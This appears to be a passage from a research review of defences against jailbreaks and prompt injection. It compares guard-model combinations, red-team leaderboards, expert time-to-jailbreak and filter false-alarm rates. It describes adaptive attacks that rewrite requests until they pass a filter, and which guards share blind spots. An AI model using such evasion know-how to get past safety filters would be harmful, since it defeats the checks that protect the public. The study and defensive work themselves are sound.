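Luo and Han tested combinations most systematically. They first ran 19 attacks on six models and picked five attacks that were strong and unlike one another. They then tested 15 defences of three kinds: guards that screen the prompt, modifications that alter the prompt or add safety text to it, and guards that screen the answer. Each attack had between 5 and 80 tries at each of 100 harmful goals, and one success was enough for the attack to count as successful on that goal. The target models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, are old and easy to jailbreak, which left the defences many attacks to stop.

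Guard models reduced successful attacks the most. WildGuard, which has 7 billion weights, cut them by 79.9% when it screened prompts and 70.8% when it screened answers. Llama Guard 3 cut them by 67.0% when it screened answers. Safety text was much less effective, with a cut of 18.1% for the best single version and 30.5% for the best combination. No defence was best on every measure, since WildGuard lowered the models' scores on ordinary requests by 9.6% when it screened prompts, while the much smaller Prompt Guard 2 lowered them by 0.8% but cut successful attacks by only 54.0%.

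The results for pairs suggest that Llama Guard and WildGuard often miss the same attacks. When they screened answers, Llama Guard alone missed 33.0% of the successful attacks and WildGuard alone missed 29.2%. If their failures were independent, the pair would miss 0.330 × 0.292 = 9.6%, but it missed 16.3%. WildGuard therefore missed about half of the attacks that got past Llama Guard, compared with 29% of attacks overall. Both are language models fine-tuned to recognise harmful conversations, so it makes sense that a disguise that works on one often works on the other.

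Two very different filters can block more attacks together than they would if they worked independently. A perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model finds improbable, cut successes by only 19.2% on its own. If it and Prompt Guard 2 worked independently, the pair would leave 37.2% of attacks, but they left 30.4%. The perplexity filter probably catches the near-nonsense strings found by automated search, while Prompt Guard 2 catches fluent jailbreak templates. A weak filter can thus usefully supplement a stronger one, though this pair also lowered scores on ordinary requests by 9.1%.

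Screening both inputs and outputs also helped. One pair of input guards let through 17.7% of attacks, and Llama Guard and WildGuard together let through 16.3% when screening outputs. All four guards combined let through 5.4%, nearly twice the 2.9% expected if the two pairs failed independently. These calculations use averages over five dissimilar attacks, so they can show which filters overlap but not exactly how much.

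Luo and Han recommend three combinations of defenses. The most secure uses two input guards, a safety reminder in the prompt and three output guards. It cut successful jailbreaks by 97.4% and added about two seconds to each answer. A combination of four guards cut them by 94.6% and added half a second. The fastest uses Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard to check only the prompt, and cut them by 86.7% with no measurable delay.

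The combinations also worked on two newer small models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a mostly different set of 200 harmful goals. The most secure combination stopped all attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on the first model and 96.3% on the second, while the cheapest stopped 90.4% and 84.8%. But on 250 harmless prompts, many with alarming words, the two larger combinations wrongly rejected 7.2% to 8.0%, about six times the cheapest combination's 1.2%.

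The study also gives some idea of what training contributes. Jailbreaks that assign the model a fixed persona succeeded on 95% to 100% of goals with Vicuna, none with GPT-4o and at most 1% with Claude Sonnet 4. Disguising the request as part of another task was far more effective against GPT-4o and Claude, with the best such attack reaching 98% on GPT-4o and 60% on Claude. In pilot runs on the leading proprietary models, success rates were near zero. This suggests that those models resist published attacks well, but it left Luo and Han with almost no successful attacks to use in measuring what an added filter would contribute.

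### Refusals and filters against the same jailbreaks

Xin and colleagues tested ten attacks on GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and five open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They applied six filters to the prompts and, where the filter supported it, to the answers. The table gives their results for plain requests and for one attack, in which another model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request to Mistral. Without a filter, that attack succeeded 98% of the time.

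| Filter | Plain harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Rewritten requests let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, a reasoning model used as a classifier | 99% | 14% | 1% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 8% |
| GradSafe, which reads the model's gradients | 97% | 12% | 11% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 77% | 5% | 28% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 55% |

Xin and colleagues conclude that filters are currently winning, citing PromptGuard and o3. PromptGuard's score is worthless because it also flagged every harmless request. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* that a defence can likewise score as robust by always returning safe but uninformative text. The result for o3 is more convincing, but o3 took about seven seconds and cost about one US cent per exchange, while Llama Guard took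 0.03 seconds. A fair ranking would set every filter's threshold to give the same false positive rate, as Anthropic did when it tuned its classifiers, but none of the three large studies does this.

Checking both prompts and answers worked well because each check caught attacks that the other missed. When an attack on GPT-4o encoded the request, Llama Guard flagged 39% of the prompts and 85% of the answers, and 13% of attempts passed both checks. When an attack built up gradually over several turns, Llama Guard flagged 95% of the prompts but only 11% of the answers, and 4% of attempts passed both. The figure for answers is low partly because many of these attempts never got a harmful answer.

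The study also bears on whether jailbreaks that get past a model's refusals tend to get past filters too. The two Llama models refused more jailbreaks than the other open-weight models, and Xin and colleagues report that the jailbreaks that beat them were stealthier and passed the filters more often. The reported pass rates are poor evidence for this because they include attempts the models refused. An output filter should let a refusal through because it is harmless text, so a model that refuses more will raise the pass rate even if the jailbreaks that beat it are no stealthier.

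The filters' results on prompts avoid this problem. In two attacks where another model keeps rewriting the request, Llama Guard flagged 67% and 71% of the prompts aimed at Llama 3.1, but 87% of those aimed at Mistral in both attacks. Detection rates were also lower for Llama 2 than for the three models that refused less. This is likely because a model that keeps refusing forces the attacker to rewrite the request more, which also hides it from the filter. If so, refusals and filters miss some of the same prompts, even when the attacker isn't trying to evade the filter. But small differences deserve little weight, because a few rows in the tables are inconsistent, with detection and pass rates that should total 100% adding up to 109%.

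### When another layer does harm

Hong and colleagues ran the broadest of the three studies, with 11 models, 20 attacks, nine defences and 100 harmful requests. Six of the models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, were available only through their providers' interfaces. The other five were small open-weight models.

Attacks on the six hosted models succeeded 26.5% of the time on average without an added defence. An output filter lowered this the most, to 2.7%. Back-translation, which infers a plain version of the request from the model's answer and gives the model another chance to refuse, lowered it to 4.6%. An input filter lowered it to 9.9%. Two methods that compare the model's replies to altered copies of the prompt were the least effective, at 16.5% and 22.8%.

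The ranking by usefulness is almost the reverse. With no added defence, the models answered 89.2% of harmless multiple-choice questions correctly. The output filter lowered their accuracy by 60.6 percentage points, back-translation by 78.5 and the input filter by 69.0. The remaining two methods lowered it by 18.2 and 2.8 points.

The first three losses are too large for a commercial service, but they provide little evidence about modern classifiers because the filters were deliberately simple. The output filter looked for typical refusal wording and for phrases on a list, and the input filter removed words such as "bomb". On the open-weight models, a method that assesses each prompt's risk before deciding how to handle it did much better. It cut the attack success rate from 37.9% to 6.9%, but it also lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 4.0 points and scores on tests of following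 detailed instructions by 10 to 12 points.

Adding a layer sometimes made a model less safe. One defence appends text optimised to make models refuse, but on the open-weight models it raised the average attack success rate from 37.9% to 41.2%. For 17.7% of the attacked prompts, the model answered safely without the added text and harmfully with it. Apart from random variation between runs, a filter that only blocks can't cause this. A defence that changes the prompt can, because it also changes how often the model's refusals fail. Its effect therefore can't be calculated by simply combining the separate failure rates of the model and the defence.

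Attacks on GPT-5.2 with no added defence succeeded 4.7% of the time on average. The crude output filter achieved a similar rate across all six hosted models, but it also damaged ordinary answers. OpenAI may run its own filters on that interface, so training may not account for all of GPT-5.2's resistance. Even so, building resistance into a product can evidently reduce usefulness far less than adding a blunt filter to a weak model.

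### The same model with and without safeguards

Developers can measure what the outer layers add by attacking the same model with those layers on and off. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports this comparison for prompt injection. The tests hid professional red-teamers' attacks in web pages that the model read while working in a browser, with ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. For models using extended reasoning, the table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, counting only injections the model encountered.

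| Model | No safeguards | Existing safeguards | Updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 24.7% | 1.16% |

The existing safeguards stopped 98% of the attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.8, 78% for Mythos 5, 66% for Mythos Preview and 51% for Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview was by far the most resistant model without safeguards, but Opus 4.8 was the safest with them. A safeguard's benefit therefore depends on which attacks succeed against the model, so a developer can't measure it on one model and assume it will be the same for the next.

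Successful attempts were also concentrated in a minority of scenarios. With the existing safeguards, at least one attempt on Mythos 5 succeeded in 25 of the 129 scenarios, or 19%. If each attempt had an independent 6.5% chance of success, about 49% of scenarios would have had at least one. The safeguards and the model together seem to stop some attacks almost every time and fail repeatedly against a few others.

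Anthropic developed the updated safeguards in response to these results, so the attacks in the last column came before the safeguards. The zeros show that the company could close known gaps quickly, but not that new attacks would fail.

Results are less encouraging when attackers can make more attempts. VentureBeat, citing the system card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, reports tests of prompt injection on a model operating a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, no attempt succeeded even without safeguards, which suggests that the model's task can matter more than which layers of defense are active.

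All these figures concern prompt injection, so they are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

Filters can also lower a model's test scores by rerouting harmless work to a weaker model. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself on the Agents' Last Exam test. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to the weaker Opus 4.8, and the combined score was 22.0%, which suggests that roughly 15% of the tasks were diverted. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the gap between the two pass rates doesn't reliably measure the loss from diverting them.

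### Why adaptive attacks change the ranking

Static tests tend to favour filters over training. Attackers developed most published jailbreaks against models with trained refusals and no separate filter, and researchers choose the ones that work best on such models. Luo and Han selected their five attacks this way and acknowledge that they may have missed attacks that target particular defences. The tests therefore use attacks that people refined against refusals but did not design to beat filters.

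Xin and colleagues found that a filter can lose most of its benefit when the attack adapts to it. They used the rewriting attack on Mistral, with OpenAI's moderation tool as the filter. The standard attack stopped as soon as a judge found the answer harmful, whether or not the filter would have blocked it. The adaptive attack continued until the answer also passed the filter. The success rate was 97.6% with no filter, 28.4% with the filter and the standard attack, and 88.3% with the filter and the adaptive attack. Adapting the attack therefore cut the filter's benefit from 69 percentage points to 9, and it took only 3.4 rounds of rewriting on average instead of 2.0.

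Xin and colleagues take this as support for filters, since the attack needed more rounds of automated rewriting and still succeeded less often than it did without the filter. The increase was less than a round and a half, which is hardly an obstacle by itself, but it could matter more in a service that bans accounts after repeated blocks. This was also one of the weaker filters in their study, and the experiment doesn't show how well Llama Guard or o3 would have performed against the attack.

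Nasr and colleagues found in October 2025 that adaptive attacks defeated most of the 12 published defences they tested, including both trained defences and filters. Adaptive attacks therefore remove the advantage that either kind of defence gets from recognising familiar attacks, rather than simply reversing the ranking from static tests in favour of training.

Rankings of models can change for the same reason. A static average counts every attack equally, but an attacker needs only the best one. In Hong and colleagues' tests without added defences, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on average against GPT-5.2 and 9.2% against Gemini 3 Flash, but the strongest single attack succeeded 41.8% of the time against GPT-5.2 and 36.0% against Gemini. GPT-5.2 resisted most fixed disguises almost completely but was vulnerable to a program that searched for a prompt by trial and error. The average,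 on which GPT-5.2 did better, is more useful for judging the risk from people pasting in old jailbreaks. The worst case, on which the two models were proportionally much closer, is more useful for judging the risk from a persistent expert.

### How much depends on the judge

All three studies use language models to decide whether an attack succeeded. To test how much this affects the results, Hong and colleagues had a widely used judge score the same saved answers twice. When the judge saw the original harmful request with each answer, it marked 3% to 18% of the answers as harmful, depending on which model had helped write the attack. When it saw the full jailbreak prompt instead, it marked 83% to 94%. A disguised prompt can lead the judge to mark a harmless answer as harmful, while an answer to a disguised request may not match the original wording closely enough to count. Their main judge,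 which read only the answer, gave figures in between.

The choice of judge can change whether a defence appears to work. Measured by the main judge, the added text raised success rates by 3.2 percentage points. It lowered them by 0.8 points when measured by a second judge, which is within the margin of error, and by 2.0 points when measured by a crude test that looks for refusal wording. Hong and colleagues have not yet checked any of these judges against human ratings. Gaps of two or three points between defences are therefore too small to support a ranking, although a fall from 26.5% to 2.7% is much harder to attribute to the judge.

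## Red-team tests of deployed models

In these experiments, the researchers chose which defences to switch on, whereas red-teamers who attack a live service test all the defences that someone misusing it would face. An independent group can also run the same red-team tests on rival companies' models. But red-teamers usually can't see which layer stopped them.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests safeguards in partnership with leading developers. Its red-teamers look for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that work across a range of malicious requests and draw out answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

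The best-defended systems take much longer to break than they used to. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a public attack on the earlier system. Breaking the later one took an expert more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required developing a new attack.

A UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presents this as an improvement "between model generations". A single pair of tests is weak evidence for that. AISI doesn't name the two systems, so they may come from different developers, whose safeguards differ a great deal at any one time. The first figure would also have been higher if nobody had already published a working attack.

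Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk about his team's work at AISI, gave the same two times and rough figures for some other differences. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. AISI's report also describes both gaps, and attributes the one between developers mostly to how much effort each company puts into its defences. For the gap between domains, it notes that some monitoring models cover only one category of harm, and that a developer can be stricter where there are fewer legitimate uses.

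The 30-fold gap is within one model, so the weights are the same in both cases. A general improvement in the model's understanding should help in every domain, so the extra resistance in biology must come from something aimed at biology, such as a filter or additional training. AISI credits both for the progress, including OpenAI's deliberative alignment and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

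AISI also tested whether more capable models are harder to jailbreak. It compared models' GPQA scores with their resistance to attacks from a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan. GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies notes that the trend was positive but tiny compared with the 40-fold change that came with targeted investment. This fits Wei and colleagues' 2023 conclusion that larger models alone would not solve jailbreaks.

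AISI had not published a second trends report by late November 2026, but in February it announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation replaces an expert's hours with computation, so future measurements of the time needed to find a jailbreak may not be comparable with earlier ones.

### The FAR.AI leaderboard

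AISI keeps most of the systems it tests anonymous, while FAR.AI names the ones it tests. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same set of attacks against the leading models of four companies in July 2026, using the companies' paid developer APIs.

The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. The techniques include ways to frame the request, added persuasive material, text encodings, and fixed follow-up messages. They can be combined into more than 100 million possible attacks. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. All of these attacks were static.

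The researchers also wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for technical details with little legitimate use, and the other half make the harmful purpose plain. Testing every attack with every request would have taken 540,000 conversations per model, so the researchers filtered the attacks in three stages, separately for each model and domain.

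1. They tried each attack on eight requests and kept it if it succeeded on at least four.
2. They tried the surviving attacks on 24 new requests and kept those that succeeded on at least 12.
3. They tried what was left on all 72 requests. An attack that succeeded on at least 54, or 75%, counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

The table counts attacks that were universal in at least one domain. The average cost is what the researchers spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found.

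| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Average cost of each | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | none found | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | none found | 0 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. But across the two weaker models and five domains, the success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93, so low-effort random search was a good guide to where a skilled person would succeed.

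The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also withstood every attack, so the two zeros in the table are less likely to be flukes. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four domains.

Automated graders counted an answer as successful if it complied with the request, stayed relevant to it, and contained at least half of a list of harmful details. FAR.AI staff checked 600 answers by hand and found that the graders had wrongly passed 2.3% of the unsuccessful attempts and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. The true number of universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini is therefore probably higher.

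The errors matter most in biology, where the graders missed 33% of successes. If misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. Missed successes can't fully explain the lack of universal jailbreaks in biology, because ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did pass, but they are a reason for caution about Grok 4.5's and Gemini's good results there. They are less likely to explain Claude's and GPT's results. The staff read 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after rechecking the disputed ones, found no successful jailbreaks.

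### Putting a price on finding nothing

FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists, would cost more than about $14,000 to find. The estimate relies on a standard statistical rule. Suppose that a share p of all the attacks in a pool would work. The chance that n randomly chosen attacks all fail is

(1 − p)^n

If this chance is below 5%, an observer who has seen n failures can rule out that value of p with 95% confidence. The borderline value is about 3/n, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. The researchers accordingly calculate the cost as if they had found three working attacks instead of none. If c is the cost of testing one attack, the attacker has to spend an average of at least

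c × n/3

Suppose 1,000 attacks have all failed and each costs $10 to test. Then at most about 0.3% of the pool works, so the attacker has to test about 333 attacks on average, which costs about $3,330. The appendix's full formula also raises the cost when many successful attacks are near-copies of one another, but that doesn't affect this example. FAR.AI's inputs give $14,200 for every model and domain in which it found no successful attacks.

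The estimate depends on how long the testers searched. If the testers in the example had tried 2,000 attacks and all had failed, the estimate would have doubled to about $6,670, even though the model would be the same. A figure of $14,200 therefore can't show whether Fable 5 is more secure than Sol, or how much more either would cost to break.

It is also a bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could spend less. If 0.3% of attacks work, an attacker has a 26% chance of finding one that works in the first 100 tries, for at most $1,000 in the example. The calculation covers only attacks from the same pool, and someone with a new kind of attack might spend much less.

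*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's launch announcement, puts the gap between models at more than a hundredfold, "from $58 to more than $14,000". The two figures were calculated differently. The $58 is an average over dozens of finds, while the $14,000 is the modeled cost for an attacker who tests one attack at a time and stops at the first that works. When the researchers apply the second method to the other models, the median cost across the five domains is $164 for Grok and $393 for Gemini, so the gap is still at least 87-fold for Grok and 36-fold for Gemini.

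The choice of method matters more for comparisons between domains. Cyber is Grok's weakest domain by average spending, at $24 per universal jailbreak, but by the second method it costs $206 and is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed. The announcement also states that a $58 attack worked across every domain, but the full results include no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in biology.

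### Which layer stopped the attacks

Timm and colleagues think the strongest results come from more than a year of work on layered defences. They note that Anthropic deployed its classifiers in May 2025 and OpenAI deployed multilayered defences that July. This explanation is plausible, but the leaderboard did not test it. The researchers sent prompts and graded the responses, so a trained refusal and a filter that works perfectly would have earned the same score.

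One of their side measurements partly shows how the service works internally. They sent the harmful requests without any jailbreak and recorded how often the service rejected them before the model began to write. The table shows that share, averaged over the two sets of requests, followed by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak by the second method.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
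|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39%, $102 | 1%, $307 | 1%, none found |
| Biological | 82%, none found | 99%, none found | 90%, none found |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6%, $136 | 0%, $393 | 11%, none found |
| Explosives | 0%, $164 | 0%, $316 | 8%, none found |
| Cyber | 0%, $206 | 0%, $581 | 88%, none found |

Grok and Gemini each withstood the attacks in only one domain, the one where their services rejected most plain requests before they reached the model. This suggests that input filters provided much of the protection there. In the other domains, the models' trained refusals were not enough. Without a jailbreak, Gemini complied with only one of the 360 requests even when the researchers asked ten times, yet hundreds of disguised attacks got through.

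GPT-5.6 Sol also resisted the attacks in chemistry, explosives, and radiological and nuclear weapons, where its service rejected few plain requests in advance. Something else must have stopped those attacks, whether trained refusals, a monitor of the model's reasoning, or a filter on its answers. Claude Fable 5 can't be compared across domains in this way because its service rejected every plain request in all five.

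A partial filter does not seem to help much either. Grok's service rejected 39% of openly harmful chemistry requests, yet chemistry was still the easiest of its domains to break. A filter that misses most openly harmful requests is unlikely to catch disguised ones. All of this evidence is correlational and comes from a handful of cases, and companies that filter biology strictly have probably also trained their models hardest to refuse harmful biology requests.

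With the developer's help, a tester can examine each layer separately. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes a test of OpenAI's newest flagship model in several configurations. One version had its biology classifiers switched off, another had no biological safeguards, and others had the full production safeguards. Every production version refused a set of requests about evading biological screening throughout the assessment, while an early version with the classifiers off rarely refused them.

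From outside, the service looked perfect, although the model's own trained refusals were almost absent. A new jailbreak that got past the classifiers would have met little further resistance on these requests. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI provided an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers, and then released the model on 17 November. The earlier GPT-6 Astra did not have this weakness, so trained refusals can evidently disappear from one version to the next while the filters hide the loss.

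### Attacks outside the test

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because searching against a live model for every request would have cost too much. Its researchers acknowledge that adaptive attacks are especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told the podcast Cognitive Revolution that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible (*Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*). FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and Sol is therefore compatible with AISI's finding one in every system it tested up to December 2025. AISI's experts could revise their attacks, as could the participants in Anthropic's bounties.

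The leaderboard also tested only conversations. The models had no tools and carried out no tasks, so the results provide little evidence about attempts to use an agent to break into a network. The Fable 5 results are for the service as it was two weeks after Anthropic added a classifier in response to the June jailbreak report.

Other tests in the same year defined success differently and had less reassuring results. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco researchers got biological weapon information out of major chatbots within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%. A service can fail Cisco's test by answering some requests and still pass FAR.AI's, which it fails only if one attack works on three quarters of a domain.

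Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, this was 1.4% on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological weapons for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. OpenAI is ahead of Google here too, but only by a factor of two to four. The models are newer than those on FAR.AI's leaderboard, so Google may have improved. The measure is also different, and a small advantage per attempt can become a large one when an attack has to succeed 54 times out of 72.

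Success in Gray Swan's public contest that month depended heavily on the attacker. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts on a range of models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 successes each.

### Hours and dollars as measures

Hours and dollars measure the effort a successful attack takes more directly than an average success rate does. The theorems leave that effort unspecified, and it matters especially in a service that can ban accounts. Hours and dollars also let outsiders compare companies. FAR.AI notes that developers have usually compared each model with their own previous one, which can show progress but not whether either model is secure.

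Davies himself calls time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on who is attacking and what they already know. AISI expects a novice would have needed far longer than its expert's seven hours. A team that tests model after model also builds up methods and tools, so it may break the same safeguard faster next year.

Only the first attacker has to do the work of discovering a jailbreak. AISI's jailbreak took just 10 minutes because someone else had already found and published the method. Once an attack circulates, everyone else can use it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it. Making attacks hard to discover therefore protects a service for long only if the developer also learns of new ones and fixes the weakness quickly.

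FAR.AI's dollar figures cover the price of the queries but not the attacker's time, the cost of replacing banned accounts or the cost of building a toolkit like FAR.AI's. Timm and colleagues therefore describe the figures as a relative measure for anyone without that toolkit. The amounts also depend on the assumed search strategy. When the researchers varied how the attacker screens candidates, the median cost ranged from $120 to $925 for Grok and from $285 to about $3,300 for Gemini. The order of the models never changed, so the ranking is much more reliable than the dollar amounts. Even $14,200 would be a small expense for a state or a well-funded group.

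Neither measure accounts for how a service treats ordinary users. A service that refused every request could not be jailbroken at any price, but it would be useless to them. FAR.AI sent no harmless requests, so its results can't show whether Fable 5 rejected every harmful request because its filter is accurate or because it rejects nearly everything on those subjects. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of related harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals. But the index uses only common attack techniques and doesn't estimate how much an attacker would have to spend, so buyers would need both kinds of measurement.

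Red-team results can also go out of date even if the model stays the same. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated tests of the same models on 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Most results barely changed during October 2026, but in early November one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to answering about 57%. The simplest explanation would be a change in the filters.

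### Proposals for a common standard

Along with the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under the standard, developers should use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered attack built from its list of techniques can reliably get actionable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyber attacks. A model can pass and still be insecure, but one that fails lacks protections that competitors already use. Failure is a fair basis for criticism because the attacks take few resources and the defences are public.

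To meet the standard, FAR.AI recommends monitoring the model's reasoning and activations, filtering inputs and outputs independently, training the model to prioritise the developer's instructions, and testing combinations of attacks. Most of these measures add protection outside the model's weights. The advice draws on published defences and FAR.AI's wider red-teaming experience, because the leaderboard didn't compare defences. Developers may block the listed techniques and little else, as happened with training against fixed attacks. FAR.AI plans to revise the list and to add adaptive attacks.

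*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a broader proposal from the research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations that would fill several of the gaps left by measurements in hours and dollars. Developers would report results on shared tests by type of biological risk, and false positives on harmless prompts. They would also report how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs afterwards, which would show the size of any jailbreak tax.

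GovAI's researchers propose that developers report separately on each major way they offer a model, because a single score for "Claude" or "GPT" would hide differences in safeguards between platforms. They also want developers to specify how safeguards must strengthen as models become more helpful for biological misuse, and how they reassess safeguards after new findings. As models become more scientifically capable, they propose that developers give vetted researchers trusted access, with extra oversight wherever the model's restrictions are relaxed.

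The researchers acknowledge that current evaluations concentrate on model-level safeguards and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. They sketch a framework that would evaluate the whole service and combine the results into "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker. A service could then be rated adequate against a lone novice without any claim that it would stop a state laboratory. Setting those levels would require evidence that AISI's measurements in hours and FAR.AI's in dollars don't provide, such as how often account reviews catch a real attacker before they find a jailbreak.

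## False alarms and repairs in deployed systems

Harmful requests are much rarer in ordinary use than in red-teaming, so even a good filter can flag far more harmless requests than harmful ones once it is deployed. Suppose 10 requests in a million are harmful, and a filter catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. It would flag about 500 harmless requests along with the 9 harmful ones. This is a good filter by current standards, since Anthropic's production classifiers for weapons refused about 0.05% of traffic.

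The chance that a flagged request really is harmful is

rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

where π is the base rate, or the share of all requests that are harmful. The filter catches a share r of the harmful requests and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. In the example the result is 9/509, or 1.8%. Catching the tenth harmful request as well would raise it only to 2.0%, while halving f would raise it to 3.5%. The burden on ordinary users therefore depends almost entirely on f, even though the greatest danger may lie in the one request that the filter misses.

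Limiting a filter to a narrow domain helps when harmful requests make up a larger share of the traffic there. If all ten harmful requests are about biology, and biology makes up 1% of traffic, the filter only has to check that 1%. Even if the false-alarm rate f were ten times as high, at 0.5%, it would raise only about 50 false alarms. But biologists would then face ten times the false-alarm rate of the first example. The method works poorly for programming because if coding makes up 40% of traffic, the same 0.5% rate produces about 2,000 false alarms.

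Checking requests in stages makes a low overall false-alarm rate easier to reach. If a lightweight first stage passes on 5% of traffic, including all the harmful requests, the second stage can wrongly flag 1% of what it receives and still raise only about 500 false alarms per million requests. But the second stage receives the hardest cases, so a 1% error rate is harder to achieve there than on ordinary conversation.

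Fallback lowers the cost of each mistake. A service should stop a request if

p × H > (1 − p) × c

where p is the chance that the request is harmful, H is the harm from answering it, and c is the cost of stopping a harmless one. If H is 1,000 times c, the service should stop anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. A weaker answer is usually better than none, so suppose that falling back costs an honest user a tenth as much as a refusal. The threshold then drops to about 0.01%, and the developer can afford a much stricter filter. This works only if the weaker model gives an attacker far less help, because fallback prevents only the difference in harm between the two models.

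### Fallback in practice

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share one underlying model, so only Fable's extra safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's abilities. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on those safeguards.

The cybersecurity classifier did well in early tests. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it stopped Fable from making any progress on a set of offensive tasks in an internal test with no attempts to evade the classifier. An outside partner tried 30 static, public jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of the harmful single-turn requests.

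The safeguards also produced many false alarms. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimates that they fired on something like 5% of ordinary queries. At the base rate in the example, nearly all of those would be false alarms, about 50,000 in every million requests. One practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US cites the same 5% as Anthropic's reported false positive rate, but saw far more blocks when testing legitimate security prompts. Both findings can be right, because the average rate across all users can be low even if people who discuss software flaws all day trigger the filter constantly.

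Mowshowitz defends releasing Fable with a filter that sends 5% of requests to the older Opus 4.8. He argues that Anthropic was never going to offer Mythos to the public, so users would otherwise have had Opus 4.8 for every request. This is a good argument for someone choosing between the models on launch day, but a weaker defence of Anthropic's timing, because the company could also have released Fable later with a more precise filter. Anthropic estimated that this would have taken weeks or months for biology.

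Users can judge a fallback only if they know about it. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic planned to alter some requests about building frontier models and steer the answers without telling users. It dropped the plan within 48 hours after a strong public reaction, and users can now see whenever the service switches models.

### The safety margin

Many of the false alarms resulted from a deliberate choice. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories and sets its classifiers to block far more than the ones it considers dangerous.

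| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
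| Benign | Debugging, patching, analysing logs | Allow, though some blocks will occur |

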